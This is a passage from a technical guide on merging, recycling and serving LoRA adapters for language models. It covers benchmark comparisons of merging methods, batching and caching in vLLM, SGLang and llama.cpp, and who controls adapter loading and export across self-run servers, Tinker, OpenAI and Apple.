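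2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding up what remains. The top left is positive. The top right is negative, since 4 − 5 = −1.
3. Average the entries that have the chosen sign. The top left becomes (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and the top right becomes −5, because the 4 has the wrong sign.

The top right therefore gets all of adapter 2's change and none of adapter 1's, even though the two adapters' preferences were almost equally strong there.

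**LoraHub** finds a separate coefficient for each adapter by trying different values on a few examples of the new task. It needs no gradients, so it can run on a machine that can use the model but not train it. As Liu and colleagues implement it, the coefficients can be negative, so the search can also subtract an adapter:

W′ = W + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂

**Arrow** doesn't merge the adapters at all. At every layer, it chooses adapters separately for each token by comparing the layer's input, x, with the input direction vᵢ to which adapter *i* responds most strongly. The size of the match, |vᵢ·x|, determines the adapter's share, pᵢ:

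y = Wx + Σ pᵢΔᵢx

For the two adapters in the table, v₁ is about (0.84, 0.55) and v₂ about (−0.36, 0.93). A token with x = (1, 0) scores 0.84 for adapter 1 and 0.36 for adapter 2. A token with x = (0, 1) scores 0.55 and 0.93. If Arrow uses only the highest-scoring adapter, the first token goes to adapter 1 and the second to adapter 2, so the adapters don't cancel each other. Arrow needs no training because it computes these directions from the weights. However, the software has to keep every adapter in memory, and a high score doesn't prove that the adapter is useful for that token.

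The same numbers show that comparing weights can give ambiguous results. The cosine similarity of the two adapters is −0.22, which suggests that they conflict, but the variant that ignores opposing changes gives 0.30, a moderate match.

### Merging four audited adapters

Aharon and colleagues compared merging methods on four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had passed their audit. The adapters were for mathematics, code, general language and medicine. The main test was GSM8K. They also used HumanEval, which measures programming, and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems.

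| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| MagMax | 68.5% | 52.4% | 16.8% |

DARE randomly drops some of each adapter's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate. On average this leaves the plain sum unchanged, so it isn't surprising that the two scores are close. MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight. (A repeat of the plain sum gave 61.5%, the figure in the wrong-base experiment described earlier.)

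Task arithmetic and TIES clearly avoid the drop in GSM8K score that plain summing causes, but neither scores meaningfully above the base model, since the standard error is about 1.3 points. On HumanEval, every merge did worse than the base model, although one of the four adapters was for code. The gains of up to 1.8 points on MATH-500 are about one standard error.

The comparison mainly measures how well each method preserves what the base model could already do. Setting λ to zero would preserve it perfectly and would beat every merge in the table on HumanEval. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that none of the four adapters helped with GSM8K when used alone, which left the merges little to gain there. In six tests of single adapters, the only clear improvement was one point on MATH-500 from the mathematics adapter, so the merges had few benefits to combine.

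The mathematics adapter is also much larger than the others, with a total norm of 16.6 compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for each of the rest. If the four changes point in unrelated directions, the mathematics adapter accounts for about 98% of the squared norm of their sum. Plain summing is then close to using that adapter alone at full strength, and task arithmetic is close to using it at half strength. Checking the norms before merging would reveal this imbalance, and giving the largest adapter a smaller coefficient may reduce it.

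Aharon and colleagues also searched for the best coefficient for each adapter, including negative ones. For GSM8K, they found a coefficient of −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, which subtracts half of the adapter. This gained 8.5 points on the small set of problems used in the search. On the full tests, the coefficients they found beat plain summing on all three benchmarks but did not beat task arithmetic or TIES. This shows why the final score has to come from questions not used in the search.

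A second experiment merged two audited adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The order on GSM8K was the same, with task arithmetic first, then TIES, plain summing and DARE. This time the mathematics adapter helped by 2.9 points on its own, so the ranking doesn't depend entirely on having unhelpful adapters. Auditing still mattered more than choosing a sophisticated method. Using the audited set raised the GSM8K score by 11.1 points for one method that tries to keep adapters from interfering with each other. On that set, the same method beat plain summing by about 2 points.

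### Recycling 958 public adapters

Four adapters are too few to test the larger hope that someone with a new task could assemble a good model from the thousands of adapters already on the Hub. Liu and colleagues tested it with 958 public LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They excluded adapters that lacked a licence or safetensors weights, had unusual settings such as a different rank in some layers, or contained impossible shapes or corrupt values.

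The 62 target tasks ranged from multiple-choice science questions to open-ended writing. For each task, the researchers used 100 examples, 80 for training and 20 for validation, and tested the result on separate questions. They also trained a new LoRA for each task on the same 100 examples.

They began by attaching the public adapters one at a time and tuning their strength in each matrix. On several tasks, the best raised the base model's score by more than 5% in relative terms, and many others raised it by 1% to 5%. But few did noticeably better than the new LoRA, and on some tasks no adapter in the pool helped much.

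Next came the merges. Most of them used 30 adapters, which some methods chose at random and others by their accuracy on the task's examples. Besides the methods above, the comparison included:

- TSV, which merges only the main directions of each adapter's change.
- AdaMerging, which uses gradients to tune a coefficient for each adapter in each matrix.
- π-Tuning, which trains the adapters and their coefficients together and adds an untrained LoRA to the mix.
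- The researchers' own method, which they chose after a wide search over designs. It picks the most accurate adapters and, like AdaMerging, tunes their coefficients matrix by matrix.

The base model averaged 46.7% without examples in its prompt, and the new LoRA averaged 65.7%. The merges scored as follows:

| Method | Public adapters only | Public adapters and the new LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| TIES | 46.7% | 46.6% |
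| Arrow | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| TSV | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| Average of all adapters | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Average of 30 adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| π-Tuning (20 adapters) | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Methods that don't tune coefficients on the task's examples barely improved on the base model with only public adapters. Adding the new LoRA helped most of them, but they all still did worse than the new LoRA alone. Averaging reduces the new LoRA to a small fraction of its strength, and Arrow can route tokens to less useful adapters.

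TIES's main result, both in Aharon and colleagues' experiment and here, is a score close to the base model's. That looks like a success in their experiment, where the aim was to preserve GSM8K performance, but a failure here, where the aim was to learn a new task. Liu and colleagues also found TIES very sensitive to its settings, and suspect that a method designed for full fine-tuning is poorly suited to LoRA.

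The tuned methods did much better. With only public adapters, AdaMerging almost matched the new LoRA, but it trained on the same 100 examples. If all 30 adapters cover the seven projections, it adjusts 6,720 coefficients, which makes it another way of fine-tuning. LoraHub adjusts only 30 coefficients and achieved about half of the new LoRA's improvement over the base model. That could be useful to somebody who can't train at all, though putting some of the examples in the prompt is worth trying first.

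#### Random adapters

The best merge beat the new LoRA by 1.8 points. To test whether the public adapters' knowledge was responsible, Liu and colleagues replaced those adapters' weights with random numbers of the same typical size, left the new LoRA unchanged, and retuned the coefficients. The average was 67.2%, only 0.3 points below the result with real adapters.

Most of the 1.8-point gain therefore doesn't come from what the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the merging procedure acts as regularization, meaning that it keeps the model from fitting its few training examples too closely. Standard forms of regularization didn't produce the same gain, though. The best of them, dropout of 0.5 (randomly switching off half of the adapter's inputs during training), reached 65.9%. The gain may also come from adjusting the new LoRA's strength in each matrix. Tuning only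 those strengths, with no other adapters merged in, would test this.

The result with random numbers applies only when the merge includes the new LoRA. Without it, adapters chosen for their accuracy clearly beat adapters chosen at random from the pool, so they do contain something useful. The difference becomes negligible once the new LoRA is added. The tuned coefficients fit this pattern, since the new LoRA's is much larger than any public adapter's.

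#### Closely related adapters

Earlier studies had reported substantial gains from merging, usually with adapters that the researchers had themselves trained on a chosen set of tasks. Liu and colleagues recreated those conditions with the 62 LoRAs from their experiment. For each task, they merged its LoRA with the LoRAs from other tasks that were most accurate on its examples. This worked consistently better than merging with public adapters, and the results improved somewhat as they added more LoRAs.

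They then removed the best-matching LoRAs from the pool and merged the next ones in the ranking. The benefit shrank as they removed more, and after 20 removals it had fallen almost to the level of random weights. Related adapters can therefore help, but only if they are closely related.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results with public adapters. Better ways of finding the right adapters may be needed, or public adapters may be incompatible with the new LoRA because their creators used different data and settings. The removal experiment supports the first explanation, or the simpler possibility that the right adapters often don't exist. All 62 LoRAs came from the same team and had the same amount of training data, yet the less related ones were no more useful than random numbers. Incompatibility may worsen the results, but it isn't needed to explain them.

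Defective adapters are another possible cause. Aharon and colleagues object that the filters for the pool of 958 could catch bad shapes and corrupt values but not an adapter trained on another version of the model. Adapters with almost no effect would also pass. Such adapters probably lowered the scores for random selection and for the average of all 958. They are a less convincing explanation for the best method's result, because that method tested the adapters on the task and kept the 30 most accurate.

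### How far public adapters can serve as parts

The evidence is against building a model for a new task by combining adapters from the Hub. With 100 labelled examples, a user can train a LoRA that does about as well as the best merge of public adapters, without searching through a thousand candidates or checking their licences and safety. Even with ten or twenty examples, it makes sense to try a prompt and a new LoRA before merging.

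If adapter cards listed the task, data and training settings in a standard form, searches would be somewhat more likely to find the rare adapter trained on a closely related task, which Liu and colleagues' methods may have missed. But an adapter that close to the user's task might work well by itself, so it should be tested alone first.

Merging is more promising within one organization, where the same people train several adapters for related tasks on one base model. For example, 林 reports that Hugging Face merged its three November harness adapters into one "super adapter" meant to work in all three harnesses. The right test compares the merged adapter with each separate adapter in its own harness and, if the data is still available, with one LoRA trained on all the tasks together.

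The public adapters most worth reusing are complete ones whose training would be hard to repeat. A classifier trained on 100 examples is easy to replace, but training a harness adapter may have required two days of GPU time and hundreds of tasks with working verifiers. Downloading one can save that work if it still beats the base model at the reasoning effort and time limit the user plans to use.

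## Serving many adapters from one base model

An operator with many adapters can merge each one into its own copy of the base model, or keep a single copy and compute the adapters alongside it. Merging suits one heavily used adapter. For almost any larger collection, sharing one copy is better because it needs far less memory and lets requests for different adapters run together.

### One copy per adapter or one shared base

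Processing one token through a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns takes *dk* multiplications. An unmerged adapter of rank *r* adds *rk* multiplications for A and *dr* for B, or *r*(*d* + *k*) in total. For the query projection of Llama-3.1-8B at rank 16, that is 131,072 multiplications on top of 16.8 million, an increase of 0.8%. Over all seven projections, the increase is 0.6%.

The actual slowdown can be much larger than the added arithmetic suggests. In a test by Li, Wang and colleagues, generation took 24% longer. An adapter on all 224 matrices adds 448 small multiplications per token, and each has a fixed start-up time on the GPU that depends little on its size.

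The benefit of sharing one base model is much clearer for memory. The sizes in this table are for 16-bit weights, so a rank-16 adapter takes up 84 MB on the GPU, half the size of the usual 32-bit file.

| Adapters of Llama-3.1-8B | One merged copy each | One shared base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 10 | 161 GB | 16.9 GB |
| 100 | 1,606 GB | 24.4 GB |
| 1,000 | 16,060 GB | 100 GB |

An 80 GB GPU can hold four merged copies of the model with some working memory to spare, so serving 100 adapters this way would take 25 GPUs. If the adapters share one base model, all 100 fit on a single GPU.

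Sharing a base model also allows batching, or processing several requests at once. To generate a token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights, and it can use them for many requests in nearly the same time as for one. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that a step took 11 milliseconds for one short request and 13 for 32. Requests for 32 different merged models can't share a step because their weights differ. Even with enough memory for all the models, one GPU would have to run 32 steps in turn, which would take about 350 milliseconds.

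A third option is to keep one copy of the base and merge one adapter into it at a time, subtracting each before adding the next. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared this with computing adapters alongside the base. Merging was faster with one adapter, but its performance declined with more than two because the GPU was underused during each switch. Repeated switching can also leave rounding errors in the base, because adding a change to 16-bit weights and then subtracting it doesn't always restore the original values. NVIDIA recommends merging only for a deployment that serves a single task.

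### The path of a request

A request has to name its adapter. In vLLM, the name goes in the field that normally holds the model's name, so an insurer's program would ask for `claims-adapter` instead of the base model. The base model remains available under its own name, so a program with an outdated setting that still names the base model gets fluent answers from the unadapted model and no error message.

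The server then checks whether the adapter is already on the GPU. If the adapter is only in the server's main memory, copying it to the GPU takes around 2 milliseconds, according to Chen and colleagues. A generation step takes around 30 milliseconds, so their system, Punica, copies the adapter during the current step and adds the new request to the next one. Fetching an adapter from elsewhere takes much longer. A 168 MB file takes at least 1.3 seconds to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second, and the first user of a rarely used adapter has to wait for the transfer.

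S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory. It uses the queue of waiting requests to predict which adapters the next batch will need, so it can copy them to the GPU in advance.

#### Keeping or evicting adapters

Adapters compete for GPU memory with the KV cache, which stores a key and a value for every token in every layer so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The cache grows with the text and is freed when the request ends. Adapters are also loaded and unloaded, and their size depends on their rank. If the two have separate, fixed areas of memory, one area can be full while the other has unused space.

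S-LoRA stores adapter weights and the key-value cache in one memory pool, divided into pages that each hold one vector of the model's hidden size. A matrix of rank 16 takes up 16 pages, the same as the keys for 16 tokens in one layer. The pages don't have to be next to each other, so an adapter can use any that are free. Llama-3.1-8B has narrower keys and values than the models in the paper, so an adapter takes up more space relative to a cached token. A rank-16 adapter takes the space of 640 cached tokens, and 100 of them take the space of 64,000.

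When the space for adapters is full, the server has to evict one, usually the least recently used. This works well if the same few adapters stay popular.

#### Batching different adapters

For token *i* in a batch, each adapted layer computes

yᵢ = Wxᵢ + sBAxᵢ

where *s*, B and A belong to the adapter that the request named. W is the same for everyone, so the GPU can compute Wxᵢ for the whole batch in one operation.

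Punica introduced a fast way to compute the second part. Suppose a batch has 20 requests for a claims adapter, 11 for a chess adapter and one for the base model. Punica sorts them by adapter, so the GPU can process each adapter's requests as a group. One operation applies each A to its group, and another applies each B. The request for the base model gets no correction. S-LoRA extended this to adapters of different ranks without padding the smaller ones with zeros. Padding a rank-8 adapter to match one of rank 64 would waste seven eighths of the computation.

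On a 7-billion-parameter model, Punica generated about 1,044 tokens per second regardless of how the requests were divided among adapters. vLLM, running without adapters, reached 1,140 when every request was for the same model. The 8% difference is a rough estimate of how much the adapters slow generation, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

Punica's headline result, 12 times the throughput of other systems, applies to requests spread over many adapters. The other systems couldn't mix adapters in a batch, so they often processed only one to three requests at a time. Chen and colleagues left out those systems' switching costs, which favored them in the comparison. But vLLM can now mix adapters itself, so the result is of little use for judging current software.

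Sheng and colleagues tested much larger collections. These are requests per second for Llama-7B with rank-8 adapters on one 80 GB GPU:

| Adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM with merged copies | PEFT, switching adapters between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

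S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000, because adapters outside the current batch take up main memory but almost no GPU time. Its advantage over merged copies depended on how many copies the GPU had to hold. With a 13-billion-parameter model and only two adapters, S-LoRA handled 4.49 requests per second, 17% more than the 3.83 handled by merged copies. An operator with two adapters and enough memory could reasonably choose either.

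### Why adapters can't normally share a cache

Servers often save the KV cache of text that many requests share, such as a long system prompt, so that they don't have to process it again for later requests with the same opening. This works only if the requests use the same adapter.

An adapter can change the key and value projections themselves, so that a key is (W + sBA)x instead of Wx. Even if the adapter leaves those projections alone, it changes the output of the first layer, so every later layer gets a different x and computes different keys and values from it.

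Serving several adapters takes the most extra compute and memory when they all process the same long text. If five agents, each with its own adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, work on one 10,000-token document, the server has to process 50,000 tokens instead of 10,000 and store 6.6 GB of cache instead of 1.3 GB.

Kliukovkin counts nine systems from 2025 and 2026 that deal with this problem. Eight of them either produce inexact results or are incompatible with existing adapters. The exception, ELORA, manages adapters and caches together without changing either.

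| Approach | Example | Works with existing adapters? | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate cache for each adapter | Ordinary serving | Yes | Yes |
| Share a large base part and add a small part for each adapter | ForkKV, PReCache | Yes | No |
| Let an ordinary adapter continue from the base model's cache | RouteKV | Yes | No |
| Switch the adapter on only after the shared text | aLoRA | No | Yes |
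| Change the model so that its variants can use one cache | ICaRus | No | No |

aLoRA, short for activated LoRA, is the easiest to picture. The base model reads the document, and the adapter becomes active only when a particular sequence of tokens appears, for example at the start of an instruction to check the claim for fraud. Everything before that point is the base model's own cache, so any number of such adapters can use it. An ordinary adapter learned with its changes active throughout the text, so it needs retraining to work in this way. The vLLM version of aLoRA reduced the time for the adapter's step by a factor of up to 58, as Kliukovkin reports. That saving applies to one step of a longer process and depends on how much text the adapters share.

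The reported losses of quality from the approximate methods are small, but they were measured on different tasks, so it is hard to say which method loses least. An operator who wants to try one should compare its answers on their own task with those from separate caches. Caches can also become outdated. An operator who replaces an adapter's weights under the same name should make sure that the server no longer uses states from the old version.

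### What vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp document

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* and SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describe similar systems, and SGLang's guide credits both Punica and S-LoRA for its techniques. llama.cpp serves a different need.

| | vLLM | SGLang | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a request chooses | Adapter's name in the model field | Base and adapter names in the model field, or a separate field | A list of adapters, each with a strength |
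| Different adapters in one batch | Yes, up to a set limit | Yes, 8 by default | No |
| Which adapter to evict | Least recently used | Least recently used, or the first one loaded | Not applicable |

vLLM can load adapters at start-up, through a loading endpoint (an address that accepts commands while the server runs), or automatically from a folder or the Hub when a request first names them. The last two are off by default because of their security risks. An operator can also replace an adapter's weights without stopping the server, which is useful when reinforcement learning keeps producing new versions.

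vLLM's default limits are low. According to *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide from the model-serving project KServe, vLLM accepts ranks up to 16 and keeps one adapter on the GPU unless the operator changes these settings. With one adapter at a time, requests for different adapters have to take turns, and most of the benefit of sharing the base is lost. The rank limit also excludes about two fifths of the public adapters in Kliukovkin's census.

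SGLang has more controls for uneven traffic. An operator can pin an adapter so that it stays on the GPU, but at least one slot must remain unpinned, or requests for all other adapters would stop. If a request waits longer than a chosen time, SGLang can stop giving new requests to one of the running adapters until its slot is free. This prevents a few popular adapters from holding every slot, but it is also off by default.

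Another SGLang option loads adapters while the GPU is doing other work, but this can increase the total time. In an example from SGLang, four adapters take 2 milliseconds each to load, and processing one prompt or a batch of four takes 20 milliseconds. If the server loads all four adapters and then processes the prompts in one batch, the total is 4 × 2 + 20 = 28 milliseconds. If it starts each prompt as soon as its adapter is ready, it may have to process them separately, which takes 2 + 4 × 20 = 82 milliseconds. The option helps when loading is slow compared with processing the prompt, as with large adapters that change often.

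According to the llama.cpp documentation in *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request*, a request can combine several adapters, for example one at a strength of 0.5 and another at 1.1. Any adapter the request doesn't list gets a strength of zero. Requests with different lists don't share a batch, so llama.cpp works well for one person trying out adapters but poorly for a service with hundreds of customers.

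### Why published speed-ups can't be ranked

Researchers have proposed dozens of systems since Punica and S-LoRA. Kliukovkin examined 62 of them in November 2026 and concluded that one can't tell from their papers which is fastest.

The main reason is that they compare themselves with different things under the same name. "vLLM" was a baseline in 27 papers, but it had at least five meanings:

| What "vLLM" meant | Papers |
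|---|---|
| vLLM's own support for multiple adapters | 17 |
| Adapters merged into the model | 6 |
| The base model with no adapters | 3 |
| vLLM next to a separate training program | 3 |
| The researchers' own method of swapping whole models | 1 |

(Three papers used two of these, so the numbers add up to 30.) Suppose system X is ten times as fast as merged copies, and system Y is 1.5 times as fast as vLLM's own adapter support. If that support is itself ten times as fast as merged copies, Y is 1.5 times as fast as X, even though its reported speedup is much smaller.

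Reported gains over vLLM range from a few percent to 57.9 times, but the papers set up their vLLM baselines differently. dLoRA reports the largest gain, against a baseline that used merged models. EpiLoRA reports gains of 5% to 9% over a tuned version of vLLM's adapter support. One system's gain can also vary widely with the number of adapters. LoRazor was 3.02 times as fast as vLLM with 128 adapters, but only 1.04 to 1.12 times as fast with four. Only 11 of the 39 papers that used a serving system as a baseline gave its version, which makes the results harder to compare.

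The tests were also smaller than the titles of some papers suggest. Among the 47 systems with a stated number of adapters, the median main experiment used 20, and only four used 1,000 or more. Larger numbers usually came from separate tests, often with random weights or many copies of a few real adapters. Random weights are fine for measuring the speed of an exact method, but they can't be used to measure how much quality an approximate method loses.

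Kliukovkin could inspect code or other research files for only 24 of the 62 systems, which makes the tests hard to repeat. S-LoRA, the most common research baseline, has had no changes since January 2024.

Kliukovkin found no public log of language-model requests that shows which adapter each request used, so researchers have to make up the pattern of demand or borrow it from other data. Sheng and colleagues, for example, used logs from a website where people compare chatbots and treated each chatbot as an adapter. A cache that works well on such traffic may work worse for a real service, where the popular adapters could change every few hours.

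Kliukovkin didn't run any of the systems, and used a language model to help extract the data. A second check changed at least one field in about nine out of ten records, so some of the counts may still be slightly wrong. But small errors wouldn't affect the conclusion, because the baselines clearly differ. An operator choosing between systems has to test them on the same hardware with the same adapters and traffic.

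### What production data shows

The best public data on how adapters are used in production comes from image generation, not text. Zhang, Liao and colleagues analysed 24 days of records from Alibaba's commercial image service in late 2024 (*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, 2026). Customers used 874 different adapters. About 22% of the 68,195 recorded jobs used an adapter, and only 1.6% used more than one.

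Demand was uneven. The 44 most common adapters, the top 5%, made up 53.5% of all occurrences, while the median adapter appeared only five times. A server that kept those 44 loaded would have had the right adapter ready slightly more than half the time. A cache that follows changes in demand might do better, but the size of the gain can't be measured because the records that identify adapters have no timestamps.

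Jobs with one adapter took 39.2 seconds on average, 66.1% longer than the 23.6 seconds for jobs without one. Loading an adapter took a median of 4.38 seconds, just over a quarter of the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the rest to merging the adapter into the model. However, they didn't compare the same jobs with and without an adapter. People who use adapters may also ask for larger or more detailed images, so the adapter's own effect could be well below 66.1%. The figure also isn't a good guide to language models, where a server can load an adapter in milliseconds and leave it unmerged.

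Kliukovkin cites figures from LoRAServe's developers showing that one language model in a single region had over a thousand adapters, but five of them received more than 70% of the requests. With traffic like that, it may be worth merging the most popular adapter into its own copy of the base model and serving the rest from a shared copy.

### Recognizing and measuring a poor set-up

Many faults in multi-adapter serving look like a slow or mediocre model.

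| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers match the base model's | The request names the base model | Log which adapter answered each request |
| "Model not found" for an adapter that exists | Wrong capitalization, or the adapter is missing from one of the machines | Copy the name exactly and list the adapters on every machine |
| Small batches despite a long queue | The limit on adapters per batch is too low | Raise it and measure again |
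| Slow first answers from rare adapters only | The server loads them from disk or the network | Keep more adapters in main memory, in 16-bit form |
| Too little memory for long conversations | The maximum rank or number of slots is too high | Set the maximum to the highest rank in the collection |
| A few customers wait far longer than the rest | Popular or pinned adapters hold the slots | Pin fewer adapters and limit the waiting time |
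| The adapter's effect is weaker than in testing | The server applies it to only some of its layers | Check the setting for target layers |
| Nonsense from a mixture-of-experts model | The operator declared the wrong weight layout | Compare the names of the matrices with the documentation |

The maximum rank matters because a server may reserve every slot at that size. With a limit of 256, a slot for Llama-3.1-8B uses 1.3 GB even if it holds an 84 MB adapter, so eight slots use nearly 11 GB. A vLLM setting that restricts adapters to certain layers for speed can cause the weaker effect. An adapter trained on seven projections may behave very differently when the server applies only one of them. The last fault affects models that divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts". In vLLM's mixed-format mode, the operator must specify how an adapter stores the experts' weights, and a wrong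 setting produces garbage output without an error.

Larger deployments can have faults when their programs are set up inconsistently. If one machine reads prompts and another generates answers, both need the adapter, as NVIDIA points out for its Dynamo software. Anyscale, whose software spreads requests over several copies of a server, requires each copy's adapter limit to match the limit in vLLM.

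To find out how well a set-up works, the operator can run the same prompts in four ways:

1. The base model alone.
2. One adapter for all requests.
3. Many adapters that are already on the GPU.
4. The full collection, with demand as uneven as in the operator's own logs and some adapters that the server has not yet loaded.

The difference between the first two runs is the overhead of computing an adapter. The third run adds the overhead of mixing adapters, and the fourth adds the overhead of loading and evicting them. If the collection is small, a fifth run with merged copies shows whether sharing is worthwhile.

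Each run should record requests per second, time to the first token, and total time per request. Sheng and colleagues also report the share of requests that get their first token within six seconds, which is closer to what users notice than an average. It helps to separate the results for loaded and unloaded adapters, because every rarely used adapter can have a two-second wait even when the average is good. Measuring the slowest 1% of requests takes a large sample, since a test of 200 requests includes only two of them.

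Speed tests don't show whether each request got the right adapter. To check this, the operator can send a few fixed prompts to every adapter while the server is busy and compare the first-token probabilities with those from a run with only that adapter loaded. Small differences are normal, but a large one suggests a wrong adapter, missing layers or an outdated cache.

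## Who can change a deployed model

A server such as vLLM can attach an adapter in milliseconds, so whoever controls adapter loading can change a deployed model's behaviour almost immediately. Who has that control depends on where the base weights are and who runs the software that serves them.

| Arrangement | Who can attach an adapter | Who can inspect or remove it | Who can take it elsewhere |
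|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights on the user's machine | The user | The user | The user |
| Self-run server with a loading endpoint | The operator, and anyone else who can reach the endpoint | The operator can inspect it; anyone who can reach the endpoint can remove it | The operator |
| Host that trains and runs customers' adapters (Tinker) | The customer, on base models the host offers | The customer and the host | The customer, if the terms allow export for that base |
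| Closed model tuned through its maker (OpenAI) | OpenAI, using the customer's data | OpenAI holds the weights; the customer can only test or delete the model | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Operating-system model (Apple, version 26) | App developers with Apple's permission | The developer, while Apple can end support | The developer has the file, but it fits only one version of Apple's model |

A user with the base weights on their own machine can change the model without anyone's permission. The developer of the base model can't see which adapters the user attaches or switch them off, so it can restrict the user only through the licence. In the other arrangements, someone else has some control over changes to the model.

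### Loading endpoints on a self-run server

An operator can add adapters to vLLM while it runs only after turning on `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. The server then accepts commands at two addresses, one for loading an adapter and one for unloading it. A loading command needs only a name and a path to the files. With the `load_inplace` option, it replaces the adapter that already has that name.

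If the insurer's server runs this way, anyone who can reach the loading address can put different weights behind the name `claims-adapter`, and the insurer's program will keep requesting `claims-adapter` without any error. The vLLM documentation therefore warns against using the feature in production outside an "isolated, fully trusted environment". An earlier version had a milder warning that users might take part in managing the adapters.

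Both addresses begin with `/v1`, like the ones for ordinary requests. A gateway that forwards everything under `/v1` to the server will forward loading commands too, so the operator has to block them explicitly.

With resolver plugins, which load adapters automatically from a folder or the Hub, even an ordinary request can trigger a load. According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, operators can also write plugins for any other source. With the folder plugin, anyone who can write to the folder can add an adapter. The Hub plugin fetches only from repositories the operator has listed, but the list doesn't specify commits, so a repository's owner could change the files after the operator has checked them. vLLM describes remote downloading as insecure and not intended for production.

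Some deployment software depends on the setting anyway. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to running vLLM on a cluster of machines, marks it as required. Requiring it is reasonable if the cluster's own control program is the only thing that can reach the loading address.

vLLM can also apply an adapter that no request names. For models that process speech or images, an operator can register a default adapter for a type of input, such as audio, and vLLM applies it whenever a request contains that input. The operator can check which adapters are loaded by requesting the server's list of models, which gives each adapter's location and base model. The base model field is empty if the operator started the server using the older, shorter format for naming adapters.

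For most operators, the safest choice is to leave runtime loading off and start the server with a fixed set of approved adapters from a local folder. An operator who needs to change adapters without a restart should let only one deployment program send loading commands, and have it check each file's hash first.

### Tinker and the right to export

In Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, the owner of a training run can download the adapter, upload it to Hugging Face in PEFT format, set an expiry date or delete it permanently, according to the company's *tinker checkpoint*. Uploads are private unless the owner chooses otherwise. The owner can also publish the adapter within Tinker and later withdraw it. Publishing lets other customers load the adapter from its path, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*.

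The contract permits less than the commands suggest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, allows customers to export "Available Weights", meaning the weights of certain open models and customers' changes to them. The terms exclude the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing, although it doesn't claim to own customers' changes to those models. In practice, users have exported adapters for its later Inkling models. For example, hemlang's Hemlock adapter is on Hugging Face in Tinker's raw format.

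The company may monitor how customers use the service, remove their content and withdraw any base model at its discretion. When a contract ends, the company will make reasonable efforts to keep the customer's weights available for 30 days, unless it ended the contract because the customer broke the rules. A customer who depends on an adapter should therefore download it as soon as training finishes.

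Having an adapter's file may not be enough to use it. The Hemlock adapter's base model has 266 billion parameters, which take up 532 GB in 16-bit form. Running that model without a host would require at least seven 80 GB GPUs for the weights alone.

### Models tuned through OpenAI

OpenAI's customers upload training examples and receive the name of a tuned model that they can call. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it stores the result as an adapter, but for the customer it works like an adapter that can't be downloaded. OpenAI's *Business Terms* grants a right to "access and use" the services. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, reports that OpenAI describes tuned models as exclusive to the customer. Exclusivity stops other customers from using the model but doesn't give the customer a copy.

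On OpenAI's forum, users asked whether they could export a tuned model (*Who owns fine tuned models?*) or transfer it to another organization (*Does anyone know if it is possible to transfer the ownership*). Other users replied that they couldn't. One developer had built a model for a client who wanted to buy it, and the best suggestion was to sell the client the training file so that the client could train the model again.

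That workaround no longer works for a client new to fine-tuning at OpenAI. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train another |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't create new training jobs |
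| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their tuned versions |

A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the result for about a week before OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI announced the shutdown three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. The company may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

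Other companies offer a partial alternative. Microsoft has extended training on gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for existing customers of its service (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog). Tessl, a software company, notes that Google and Amazon still offer managed tuning of Gemini and Claude. Customers who move to one of these services still depend on a company's decision to keep the base model running. Those who kept their training file can instead use it to train an adapter for an open model, and then store both the adapter and the model.

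### Apple's system model

From 2025, developers could train LoRA adapters for the language model that comes with Apple's operating systems. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, anyone with the toolkit could train and test an adapter, but a developer who wanted to use one in a released app had to ask Apple for a permission called an entitlement. Apple describes the entitlement as given to the developer and doesn't mention a separate review of each adapter's weights.

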